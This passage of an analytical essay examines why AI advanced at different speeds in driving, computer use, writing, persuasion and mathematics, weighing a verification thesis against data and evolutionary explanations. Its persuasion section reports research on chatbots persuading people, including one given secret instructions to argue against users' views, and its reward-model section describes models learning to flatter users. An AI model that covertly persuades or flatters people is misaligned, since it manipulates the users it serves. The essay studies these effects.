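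Simulation can supply some of the missing practice. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in place of each human driver. The simulated car avoided every crash that the human driver had started, and 82% of those in which it had to respond to someone else's mistake. But a driving simulator must also simulate how other people behave, and the equations of mechanics that made walking easy to simulate can't predict what a cyclist will do. Success in simulation is therefore weaker evidence that a car will drive well on real streets than that a robot will walk well.

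Waymo started public service long before it had driven 275 million miles, so the need to drive that far to confirm safety can't explain the wait for that service. Waymo instead uses what it calls a safety case, which is a written argument, supported by test results, that a particular version of its system poses no unreasonable risk.

The difficulty of checking could still have slowed the engineering. Confirming that a new version has 20% fewer crashes than human drivers takes about 65 million miles of road driving, or nearly four months for Waymo's fleet in 2026. At the pace of 2009 to 2015, it would have taken three centuries. Engineers had to rely on faster measures of progress, such as simulated crashes or how often a test driver had to take over, and these may not closely track the number of real crashes.

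I don't think we can use the record to divide the delay neatly among the three causes. Perception probably mattered most in the early years. After that, the shortage of rare events and the difficulty of checking are hard to separate, because a failure that happens once in millions of miles provides few examples for training a network and few cases for measuring its failure rate.

### Being able to drive and being allowed to

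Verifier's law is about training, but Kalra and Paddock's calculation is about whether to trust a finished system. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, offer a way to keep these apart. They distinguish the cost to automate a task, which falls as computing power and knowledge accumulate, from the cost to verify the result, which depends on human time and on how long it takes to find out what happened. The two costs divide work into four zones:

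| | Affordable to verify | Unaffordable to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

Catalini and colleagues point out that the first widely used AI products were chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can check in seconds. Driving complicates this explanation, because a passenger can check a ride about as easily. Someone who gets a bad picture can ask for another, so checking one result at a time is enough. But a fatal crash can't be undone, so regulators and passengers need to know the failure rate beforehand.

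A driverless taxi can therefore belong in two zones at once. Waymo has driven enough miles for a convincing comparison of injuries, which puts its driving in the Safe Industrial Zone for that measure. It has not yet driven enough for a precise comparison of deaths. The 11 billion miles needed to detect a 20% difference would take more than 50 years at Waymo's 2026 pace, although a larger fleet could cover them sooner, and a much bigger difference would take fewer miles to detect.

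Catalini and colleagues worry that competition will push companies to release systems that nobody has adequately checked. But RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) explains that putting cars on the road before they are proven safe may help them improve faster and save more lives overall, though a crash by an immature system could cause a backlash that stops the industry.

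Whether outsiders can check also depends on what companies disclose. American companies must report their crashes but not their mileage. Of the companies the institute studied, only Waymo volunteers its mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for the others. Tesla also redacts nearly everything important from its crash reports, including the account of what happened. China's largest service, Apollo Go, announced more than 118 million driverless miles by February 2026, but the Chinese government publishes no crash data.

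Even with both numbers, the work is slow. Companies were reporting scrapes that an ordinary driver would ignore, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. For *Rise of the machines*, the paper behind the institute's findings, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) therefore had to read descriptions of individual crashes and decide whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They decided that 22% of the 736 crashes met this standard. They call the method unsustainable as fleets grow. Catalini and colleagues predict this kind of bottleneck in human checking.

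### Nine benchmarks on one scale

Driving looks slow beside the sudden rise in scores on ARC puzzles, but a percentage on a puzzle test and a number of miles aren't easy to compare. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to put different fields on one scale in July 2025. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* uses the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes half the time. For most of its nine benchmarks the method was:

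1. Estimate how long people take over each task.
2. Assume that longer tasks are harder for AI in a regular way. In METR's software tests, doubling the length multiplied the odds of failure by about 1.8.
3. Find the horizon that would produce the score a model actually got, with an allowance for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions.
4. Draw a trend through the models that set a new record.

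A model with a 100-minute horizon, for example, should succeed at about 77% of 25-minute tasks and 23% of 400-minute tasks.

METR had to estimate Tesla's time horizon differently, using drivers' reports of how far the company's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, went before a person took over. It converted those distances into time by assuming speeds of 30 miles per hour in cities and 60 on highways. If takeovers happen at random and are 100 minutes apart on average, the car has a 50% chance of driving 69 minutes without one, so its horizon is 69 minutes.

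| Field | Time horizon in the first half of 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's Full Self-Driving | From drivers' reports, by the separate method | About 20 months |

Small differences in doubling time soon produce large differences in growth. Over five years, a horizon that doubles every four months grows about 33,000-fold, while one that doubles every 20 months grows eightfold.

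The Tesla figure is rough, because drivers may turn the system on mainly where they expect it to work. METR also thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla. Waymo has claimed thousands of miles between interventions since 2017, though METR isn't sure how to interpret this. Taken at face value, even 1,000 miles at 30 miles per hour would give a horizon of 23 hours, much longer than the software horizons of 2025. Yet people use those software models for work, whereas Waymo's cars didn't carry the public without a driver until 2020. A long horizon at 50% reliability is of little use for driving, which needs something closer to 99.9999%.

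One plausible explanation for the slow growth is that driving is hard to check. But Tesla's system was also the only one that METR measured in everyday use. METR measured the others on benchmarks, which tend to be easy to score and so may favour fast progress. A real car also has to carry its own computer and sensors. We can't tell from the comparison which of these differences slowed Tesla down.

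METR left video out of the main results because the length of a video barely predicted whether models could answer questions about it. On one test, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos between 30 minutes and an hour. Finding one moment in a long recording doesn't require a model to succeed at a long chain of steps.

### Clicking on buttons

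Screen-based computer use is a better test of the competing explanations than driving, because a program can grade the result. In the benchmark OSWorld, a model completes tasks on an ordinary desktop by viewing the screen and operating the mouse and keyboard. People succeed at about 72% of the tasks. METR estimates that the best models in March 2025 had a time horizon of only a minute or two on these tasks, when similar models could handle programming tasks of more than an hour.

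Many of the failures fit Moravec's paradox. OSWorld's developers examined 550 failed attempts and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of them. The models often wrote a correct and detailed plan, then missed a button that a child who can't yet read could easily hit. The developers described this as "strong planning but weak execution".

Models had this weakness even though the tasks were easy to grade, which counts against the simplest form of the verification thesis. Difficulty with clicking doesn't fully explain the weakness either. Models were about as weak on WebArena, a test of tasks on websites, even when they received the page as structured text and didn't have to find anything in a picture. Evolution is unlikely to explain that part of the gap, since reading a web page's code is a recent skill. The data explanation fits both tests better, because people rarely record each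 step they take while changing a setting or filling in a form.

The speed of improvement in computer use fits the verification thesis better than its low starting point does. Computer use was improving about as fast as software and mathematics, and was only about two years behind them. A program that draws a window also has the position of every button, so it can generate and grade unlimited clicking exercises, much as a CAPTCHA program can with distorted words. If models still missed buttons after a great deal of this practice, that would be good evidence for Moravec's explanation.

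METR's figures for computer use stop in March 2025, so they don't show whether the gap has closed since then. If horizons in both domains double at the same rate, the gap won't close. A horizon 50 times shorter is between five and six doublings behind, or nearly two years at four months per doubling. On that trend, computer use would reach the software level of March 2025 around the beginning of 2027, but by then the software horizon would also be about 50 times longer. GPT-6 Astra set records in both computer use and software engineering, so its computer-use record doesn't show that the gap is closing. METR also warns that its estimate for OSWorld is very uncertain, because it had only overall scores to work with.

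| | Driving | Screen-based computer use |
|---|---|---|
| How old is the skill? | Little more than a century, but it relies on sight and on steering around obstacles, which are very old | A few decades, but finding and touching a small target is very old |
| Who or what can check it, and at what cost? | A passenger can judge one trip; comparing safety takes millions of miles for crashes and hundreds of millions or billions for deaths | A program, almost free, on benchmarks |
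| How much training data existed? | 1.3 million autonomous test miles by 2015 and 271.3 million driverless Waymo miles by June 2026, with few serious crashes among them | Plenty of text about software, but probably few recordings of people using it step by step |
| When did AI reach human level? | Waymo had fewer injury crashes than human drivers in data from 2021 to 2024; its mileage was still too low in June 2026 to compare deaths | Not by March 2025; METR's comparison doesn't cover later models |

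## Conversation, writing and persuasion

A program can easily grade computer-use tasks, yet models were bad at them for years. Conversation is the opposite case. No program can score a letter of condolence exactly, but models could write a fluent one by November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Training on answers that a program can check became common only about two years later. At its release, ChatGPT still made mistakes in school arithmetic, which is easy to grade. If AI solved more verifiable tasks first, it should have become reliable at arithmetic before it could write fluent letters.

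### How prediction produces fluent text

Pretraining grades a model on each next word it predicts, or strictly each token, which may be only part of a word. Suppose the text so far is "She boiled the kettle and made some". The model gives every possible next word a probability. A program then looks up the word the writer used and calculates the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of that word's probability:

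| Next word | Model's probability | Loss if the writer used this word |
|---|---|---|
| tea | 60% | 0.51 |
| coffee | 30% | 1.20 |
| soup | 10% | 2.30 |

If the word was "tea", training adjusts the model so that its probability for "tea" rises slightly. At 61%, the loss would be 0.49.

Suppose writers do continue this sentence with tea, coffee and soup in these proportions. The model's average loss is 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.90, and no model that sees only these words can do better. A model that put 90% on tea and 5% on each of the others would average 1.26, because its loss would be high whenever the writer chose coffee or soup. A model therefore minimizes its loss by matching how often people write each word, not by choosing the best word.

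Predicting text well often takes more than familiarity with common phrases. The word after "The capital of Kenya is" depends on a fact. A model that can detect a customer's anger can better predict how the customer will reply to a third broken promise.

Recorded text made this kind of training possible on an enormous scale. A large model trained on 12.6 trillion words, the figure implied by Ken Goldberg's estimate, would get more than 100,000 times as many graded predictions as AlexNet got from its labelled photographs. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the other methods in modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data.

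Training a model to predict text was not enough to make a good chatbot. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could continue a news story convincingly, but it might respond to a question with more questions. For ChatGPT, OpenAI also had people write sample answers and rank the model's answers. This extra training taught the model to be helpful, but most of its fluency came from learning to predict text.

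### Is prediction itself a check?

A defender of the verification thesis can reply that few tasks are easier to check than next-word prediction. The right answer is already in the text, a program can grade billions of guesses with little computation, and the loss is lower for a near miss than for a bad one. The task has all five of Wei's properties. On this view, language models became fluent early because their training task was so easy to check.

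This reply is partly persuasive because it helps explain why companies could put so much computing power into pretraining and can still measure its progress with a single number. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. However, OpenAI measured that loss on its own computer code, so we can't tell from these figures whether its models also write better prose.

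But the reply changes the task from writing a good essay to predicting the words of an existing one. A program can check those predictions, but it can't use the same method to tell whether a new essay is good, because a brilliant sentence may be one that hardly anyone would have predicted.

It also makes the verification thesis hard to tell apart from the data explanation, because any recording can provide a check of this kind. Generalist, for example, measured how well its robot model predicted a demonstrator's next movement. By that standard, a machine could check the skill of turning a sock as soon as somebody had recorded it. If every recorded skill counts as checkable, then the claim that AI advances fastest where checks are easy and the claim that it advances fastest where recordings are plentiful predict fast progress on nearly the same tasks, and no case like this one could support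 one claim over the other.

The term "check" is more useful if it covers only tests of the result people want. Under that definition, early chatbots are good evidence for the data explanation. They also show that a skill can improve a lot without an easy check of its quality.

Karpathy allows that imitation or generalisation can produce skills nobody can verify, though he expects creative and strategic work to lag. Imitation was enough to produce a fluent chatbot. His account could still be right about later progress, once a model writes about as well as its sources and needs some other way to improve.

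### Writing after 2022

AI was better at writing than at mathematics and programming before training on checked answers became common. If the checks matter, that order should have reversed afterwards.

Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, writes in Interconnects' *I wrote an AI textbook* that models went from okay to superhuman at coding and mathematics while their long non-fiction hardly improved. He had half expected to look foolish for publishing a textbook in 2026, but he found that models still could not write a good chapter. Their individual sentences could be good, but the organisation became muddled and small errors built up. Errors used to build up in mathematics and code too, and Lambert credits training on checked answers with reducing them.

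Checking a text was easier for AI models than writing one. GPT-5.5 Pro found subtle typos throughout one author's manuscript of 200 to 300 pages, but less than 1% of the finished book's sentences came from AI.

This is one author's judgment of work that competes with his own, but evidence about fiction is similar. 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because Its Stupid and Bad* reports that the StoryScope study found AI stories tend to spell out their meaning and avoid subplots and flashbacks. A human author might write that a character felt afraid, while a model adds a tight chest, cold sweat and dimming lamplight. In August 2026 a reviewer tried a new company's model, built to make AI writing less uniform, and found its prose less predictable but "not necessarily any better" (Every, *I Tried the AI Model Built to Fix AI Writing*).

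These results bear on Erdil's 2024 forecast that AI would automate novel writing early. Two years is a short time to judge a forecast, but so far novel writing has lagged behind mathematics and programming, as the verification thesis predicts.

Writing may also lag behind code because companies have put less effort into it. In Interconnects' *Why AI writing is mid*, Lambert argues that no developer will sacrifice mathematics or coding for slightly better prose, because better prose earns little money. GPT-4.5 wrote somewhat better than other models, but OpenAI soon withdrew it because it was slow and expensive. This explanation partly overlaps with the verification thesis, because quality that is hard to measure is also hard to sell and to optimise.

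### Training a model to judge writing

Developers do have a partial substitute for an exact check, called a preference model or reward model. It works like this:

1. People read two answers to the same request and choose the better one.
2. A network learns to give each answer a score. In the usual formula, the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)), where *a* and *b* are their scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, this comes to 73%.
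3. The language model writes many new answers, the network scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

A preference model therefore turns a limited number of human judgments into an automatic verifier, as the value function did for robots folding shirts. It ranks answers quickly and cheaply, but it can be wrong about quality, and training will reinforce the answers it scores too highly. For instance, if people slightly favour longer or more flattering answers, the language model learns to pad its answers and flatter its users.

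The scores also average over people with different tastes. If 60% of readers prefer plain prose and 40% prefer ornate prose, a model that maximises the score will write plainly for everyone. In *Why AI writing is mid*, Lambert argues that this kind of averaging suppresses the quirks that give writing a voice. He observes that models without this later training can write better prose, although they do so unreliably. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) acknowledges a similar limitation in its reward model for comments on short stories, which follows the consensus of its annotators and may not suit an individual author's vision.

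*RLMR* (2025) found that, even in creative writing, it helped to check the parts that have a definite answer. Training a model only on a writing judge's scores raised its writing score from 6.14 to 6.35, but the share of complex instructions it followed fell from 74.78% to 68.42%. The researchers then added a second signal for whether the text met the user's stated requirements. Their best method of combining the two signals raised one model's writing score to 7.93.

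Other researchers have tried to build better judges. *Writing-Zero* (2025) trained one to compare two texts according to written principles and score each from 0 to 10. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) avoids collecting new ratings by training its judge to score published papers, prize-winning fiction and encyclopedia articles higher than the output of current models. This method combines the data explanation with the verification thesis, since it turns recorded texts into a verifier. However, the judge may learn superficial signs of human authorship instead of quality.

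### Tasks on which good judges disagree

A better judge can't settle every dispute, because competent readers often want different things. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, gives a formal account of this. He defines a task's reliability ceiling as

*R\** = *I*(*X*; *Y*) / *H*(*Y*)

Here *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the desired output *Y* before anyone sees the request *X*, and *I*(*X*; *Y*) is how much the request reduces that uncertainty.

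Suppose an editor wants a caption, and eight captions are equally likely to be the one the editor has in mind, which gives three bits of uncertainty. The request narrows the choice to four, removing one of the three bits, so the ceiling *R\** is 1/3. The magazine's style guide would rule out two more captions and raise the ceiling to 2/3. The choice between the last two depends on a taste that the editor can't specify, so no further information would help.

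Majumdar calls the part that the style guide could supply the resolvable gap, and the part that depends on taste the subjective gap. This gives three kinds of task:

- **Fully verifiable:** the request determines the answer, as in arithmetic or formal proofs.
- **Ideally verifiable:** some information is missing but somebody could supply it, as when a doctor orders another test.
- **Unverifiable:** a subjective gap remains whatever the model knows, as in creative writing.

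On most of the writing tests he examined, the leading models had similar scores, well below the maximum. On the mathematics tests where the leading models had similar scores, the top scores were nearly perfect. This fits his theory, but poor or inconsistent judges would produce the same pattern.

The ceiling limits how closely a model can match one particular answer, not how well it can write. If the editor would be happy with either of the last two captions, the remaining uncertainty is harmless. Majumdar allows for this in code by counting any program that passes the tests as correct. A human writer who sees only the request faces the same ceiling, so the theory can't explain why models write worse than good authors, though it helps explain why a dependable training score is hard to build.

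Another part of his argument fits Lambert's experience with chapters more closely. A verifier that inspects the text so far can catch many errors in code early, because they often break a rule that a program can check near where they occur. It can't do this for a poem, where whether a line works may depend on lines the model has not yet written. The same is probably true of an argument that runs through a whole chapter.

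### Persuading people in an experiment

Persuasion is easier to measure than literary quality, because researchers can ask people what they think before and after a conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used this method to compare AI with several groups of people. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants.

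In the main experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with a person or a model that tried to persuade them, typically for 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted about something non-political. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, chose the topics and could win up to £1,000. The results, in points on the 100-point scale, include the professional canvassers from a later experiment:

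| Human persuaders | Shift compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

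Most of the models' lead seems to come from speed. The models wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held a model to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, and its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell when a partner's claims were false.

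The models were also better than professional canvassers at raising money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the models raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

But when participants rated the proposals again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable.

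These results are hard for the verification thesis to explain, because measuring persuasion is slow and noisy. It took 1,030 conversations, or roughly 240 hours, to estimate the debaters' effect to within about 1.5 points. The models received instructions on how to persuade but no special training, and they still beat experts. Their ability probably came from general training, which may have rewarded persuasiveness indirectly, since people may prefer answers that sound convincing.

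### Persuasion in ordinary use

An experiment guarantees that the participant pays attention. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They recruited 3,160 American voters and, after four weeks of ordinary use, divided them at random into three groups for another eight weeks:

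- One group used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally.
- A control group used the normal chatbot.
- A third group used the normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. Measured as support for a payment of $1,500 a month, these shifts are about 1 and 21 percentage points, and the first is too small to distinguish from zero.

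Part of the problem was that the chatbot had few chances to persuade. It mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users in the secret group never saw the subject mentioned, although the researchers had added features to encourage talk about the economy. But even among people who received the secret arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068. A passing mention in a conversation about something else is much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

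Timing probably exaggerates the difference. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while some of the secret arguments were weeks old. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, only about 15% of AI's effect remained after several months. If the 0.36 faded as much, it would fall to about 0.05, not far from the secret chatbot's 0.034. The comparison is rough because the two studies differ in topic, country and length of follow-up.

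*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes the same gap in the 2026 American midterms. One campaign reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbots. The essay also notes that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising, yet Democrats beat their polls by about four points in key races. This is weaker evidence, because many other things affect election results and advertisements are not conversations.

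AI surpassed experts at the kind of persuasion that researchers can measure in 15 minutes. Changing votes or lasting beliefs is harder to measure, and there is little sign that AI is unusually good at it. This fits the verification thesis better than the experimental results do, but the reason may simply be that people ignore unwanted messages from any sender.

### Language is new, but influence is old

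Language is recent compared with sight or walking, and writing is only about 5,000 years old. Erdil therefore finds it unsurprising that fluent chatbots arrived before autonomous robots. The evolutionary explanation fits this order, although the abundance of text available for training also explains it.

Moravec's paradox explains AI's performance at persuasion less well. Chimpanzees form alliances and sometimes deceive one another, so reading and influencing others probably began millions of years before language. These skills also mattered for survival and reproduction. Moravec put social interaction among the last human abilities that computers would match.

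Erdil's own test, the gap between the median person and the best, also suggests that persuasion should have been a late skill for AI. The elite debaters averaged nearly nine years of competitive experience, but they moved opinions less than twice as far as ordinary people did.

A defender of the evolutionary explanation can answer that typed messages between strangers leave out most of the old skill. The models could not see a face, hear a hesitation or draw on a long relationship. They won mainly by recalling facts and writing quickly, neither of which is an old human skill. A contest in person, which is how canvassers normally work, would be a fairer test. Still, the models matched coached champions even when writing short messages at human speed, so whatever part of the old skill survives in text did not put people ahead.

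| | Everyday conversation | Long-form writing | Persuasion by text |
|---|---|---|---|
| How old is the skill? | Language is probably at least 100,000 years old | About 5,000 years | Influencing others is millions of years old; doing it in writing is recent |
| Who or what can check it, and at what cost? | A person, in seconds or minutes; preference models, almost free but with errors | Expert readers, over hours, and they often disagree; preference models, with errors | Surveys before and after, with about a thousand conversations for a reliable average; lasting effects take months |
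| How much training data existed? | Trillions of words of text | The same text, though much less of it is excellent long-form work | Plenty of recorded arguments, but few records of whether they changed anyone's mind |
| When did AI reach human level? | Fluent by 2022, though with factual errors | Not for whole chapters or books by 2026, on the evidence available | Ahead of experts in experiments published in 2026; no good evidence of this in ordinary use |

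## Mathematics with answers a machine can check

Four years after ChatGPT's mistakes in school arithmetic, AI had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

AI's success in mathematics fits the evolutionary explanation, because mathematics is a recent human skill, and also the verification thesis, because a program can check the results exactly. The two explanations differ on what had to happen before AI could succeed, so the dates are more useful for deciding between them than the success itself.

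### Training on checked answers

The training that became common around the end of 2024 is reinforcement learning on problems with known answers. One widely used method, group relative policy optimisation, works like this:

1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem. It chooses each word partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. A program compares each final answer with an answer key and scores it 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
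3. The program subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score.
4. Training makes the words of above-average attempts more likely and the words of below-average attempts less likely, in proportion to the difference.

Suppose the problem is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. There are 50 even numbers and 20 multiples of 5, and 10 numbers are both, so the answer is 100 − 50 − 20 + 10 = 40. A model makes eight attempts:

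| Final answer | Attempts | Score | Score minus the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | 1 | +0.75 |
| 30, from subtracting the shared ten twice | 4 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 50, from forgetting the multiples of 5 | 2 | 0 | −0.25 |

The average is 2/8, or 0.25. Training therefore pushes the model strongly towards the two right attempts and weakly away from the six wrong ones.

If all eight attempts are right, or all eight are wrong, every score equals the average, so every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. A model that solves a problem once in ten attempts will have at least one success in 57% of its groups. If it solves the problem once in a thousand attempts, fewer than 1% of its groups will contain a success, and nearly all the computing is wasted. The most useful problems are those the model solves about half the time.

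Grading against an answer key can also reward bad reasoning. A model might wrongly count only ten multiples of 5 up to 100 and calculate 100 − 50 − 10 = 40. Because the final answer matches the key, the attempt scores 1 and training reinforces the mistake.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared Alibaba's Qwen models before and after further training that included this method. Accuracy on nine tests rose by an average of 8.2% in the Qwen2.5 family and 35.4% in the newer Qwen3 family. Some of the gain may come from other training the models received at the same stage.

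### How Lean checks every step

An answer key is no help with a theorem, because the proof itself is the answer. Mathematicians have traditionally checked proofs by reading them. Lean lets a program do this instead, provided that someone writes the proof in enough detail. A proof that the sum of two even numbers is even might go as follows:

1. Call the numbers *a* and *b*. By the definition of "even", *a* = 2*m* and *b* = 2*n* for some whole numbers *m* and *n*.
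2. So *a* + *b* = 2*m* + 2*n*.
3. By the distributive law, 2*m* + 2*n* = 2(*m* + *n*).
4. So *a* + *b* is twice a whole number, which is the definition of "even".

Every step has to follow from a definition, an axiom or a theorem that Lean has already checked. If someone writes 2(*m* × *n*) in the third step, Lean rejects the proof. A small program called the kernel does the final check, so people need to trust only the kernel, not whoever wrote the proof.

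Eight days before the Riemann proof appeared, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard posted four questions to ask about any proof of this kind, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. The Lean and Mathlib communities answered them for this one:

1. Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis? It was already part of Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, and experts in number theory had examined it.
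2. Does the code compile? It did, without errors.
3. Does it prove that exact statement? Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version and found them identical.
4. Could it exploit a bug in Lean? Several checkers in different programming languages accepted the proof. Two of them come with their own formal proof, which assumes only set theory, that they can't accept a false one.

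Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one independent checker went through the whole exported proof in under 28 minutes. Alpöge had said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

A proof in ordinary prose appeared the same day. Alessandro Masullo had written a draft of more than 900 pages without AI and had shared it with other mathematicians months earlier. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that mathematicians were still working through it four days after the proof appeared. Torres notes that readers using AI models had reported problems in the draft within hours.

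AI also makes older proofs easier to check. In September 2026, *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that Claude had translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days. The translation has about 100,000 lines for every page of the original, partly because the proof relies on many earlier results that also needed formal proofs. How easily a machine can check a piece of mathematics therefore depends partly on how good AI already is at mathematics.

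### From the olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

In July 2025 several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, enough for a gold medal. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) explains that this didn't yet show AI could do research, because Olympiad problems, though hard, already have known answers.

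The research results came the following year:

| Date in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|
| May | An OpenAI model resolves the Erdős unit distance conjecture, the first fairly famous open problem to fall to a language model |
| August | OpenAI announces results on ten major open problems |
| September | OpenAI solves the Navier–Stokes problem, about equations that describe the flow of fluids |
| October | OpenAI releases 722 papers on 372 open problems |
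| November | Alpöge and Claude prove the Riemann hypothesis |

Williams reports that forecasters with strong records had given AI only a 10% chance of solving another Millennium problem by the end of the year. These famous problems include Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They all knew that proofs could be checked, but this didn't help them predict the date.

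djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. That is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 together, and the earlier record for a single year was four. Such counts are a rough measure. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), written before most of these results, calls the rate of solving problems from existing lists a "crude metric" and finds it hard to put a value on AI's contributions. But a jump this large doesn't depend on the exact choice of list.

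The amount of human involvement in these results varied. Torres describes the Riemann proof as the product of months of repeated work under expert guidance, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate that the computing for each October result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 on average.

OpenAI released results on about 9% of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given the model. It says the model fully solved 63% of those, or about 6% of the total. A machine could also check solutions to the unsolved problems, at least in principle, so checkability can't explain which ones the model solved.

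### How much of this did Lean check?

Lean can score a model's attempts during training, or it can confirm a result afterwards. The verification thesis depends mainly on the first role, but most of the public evidence concerns the second.

In August, OpenAI's model found its ten results as ordinary mathematical arguments. It translated them into Lean only after people had used it to prepare the papers, according to *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Only 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean proof. Leech and colleagues add that, when they wrote, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics.

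A model can therefore find new proofs without a formal check of each one. Perhaps it learned careful reasoning from problems with answer keys and then applied it to problems without them. Olympiad solutions also suggest this, since people mark them as written proofs and the models needed more than the right number. Outsiders can't tell how much Lean contributed to training because the companies haven't published their training data.

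The Riemann hypothesis also lacks one of the five properties on Wei's list, a score that rises gradually as attempts improve. Wei's main example was AlphaEvolve, a Google system that works on problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of side 1. Any smaller hexagon is a better answer, so the system can improve its guesses step by step. A proof, by contrast, fails if a single step is false. Lean reduces this difficulty because a long proof consists of many smaller theorems, and each one stays proved once Lean has verified it. Small errors therefore don't build up as they do over the chapters of a book.

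### Why there were so few counterexamples

If AI does best where checking is easiest, we might expect it to be especially good at finding counterexamples. Euler conjectured in the eighteenth century that it takes at least five fifth powers to add up to another fifth power. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin found by computer search that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. Anyone with a calculator can confirm this, whereas a proof of the conjecture would have had to cover every possible set of numbers.

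But among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up only about a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues counted 78 counterexamples among the 372 results in OpenAI's October release, or 21%. The two counts probably overlap.

A low share of counterexamples doesn't by itself show that AI finds them as hard as proofs, because a counterexample exists only if the conjecture is false. Suppose 400 of OpenAI's 4,000 problems were false conjectures and the rest were true. The model would have refuted 20% of the false ones (78 of 400) and proved 8% of the true ones (294 of 3,600). If 1,200 were false, it would have refuted 6.5% and proved 10.5%, so it would have been better at proofs.

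Comparing AI results with human results is more useful, because people work on much the same conjectures. That comparison does not suggest that AI depends on counterexamples more than people do. Decades of computer searches had also failed to find counterexamples to some conjectures before language models tried them, so the easiest possibilities had already been ruled out.

This evidence counts against the human-checkable form of the verification thesis, since people can check a short counterexample far more easily than a long proof. It is weaker evidence against the machine-checkable form, because Lean can check either kind of result with little computation. But more than half of the October results had no complete Lean proof, and for those a counterexample would still have been easier to confirm than a proof.

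### Seventy years of machine-checkable proofs

The Logic Theorist proved theorems in the 1950s, nearly seventy years before AI began to solve famous open problems. This delay is hard to explain if abstract reasoning is, as Moravec wrote, "not all that intrinsically difficult".

The order of events is also a problem for Moravec, who expected computers to master theorem proving long before locomotion. Four-legged robots learned to walk years before AI could do research mathematics.

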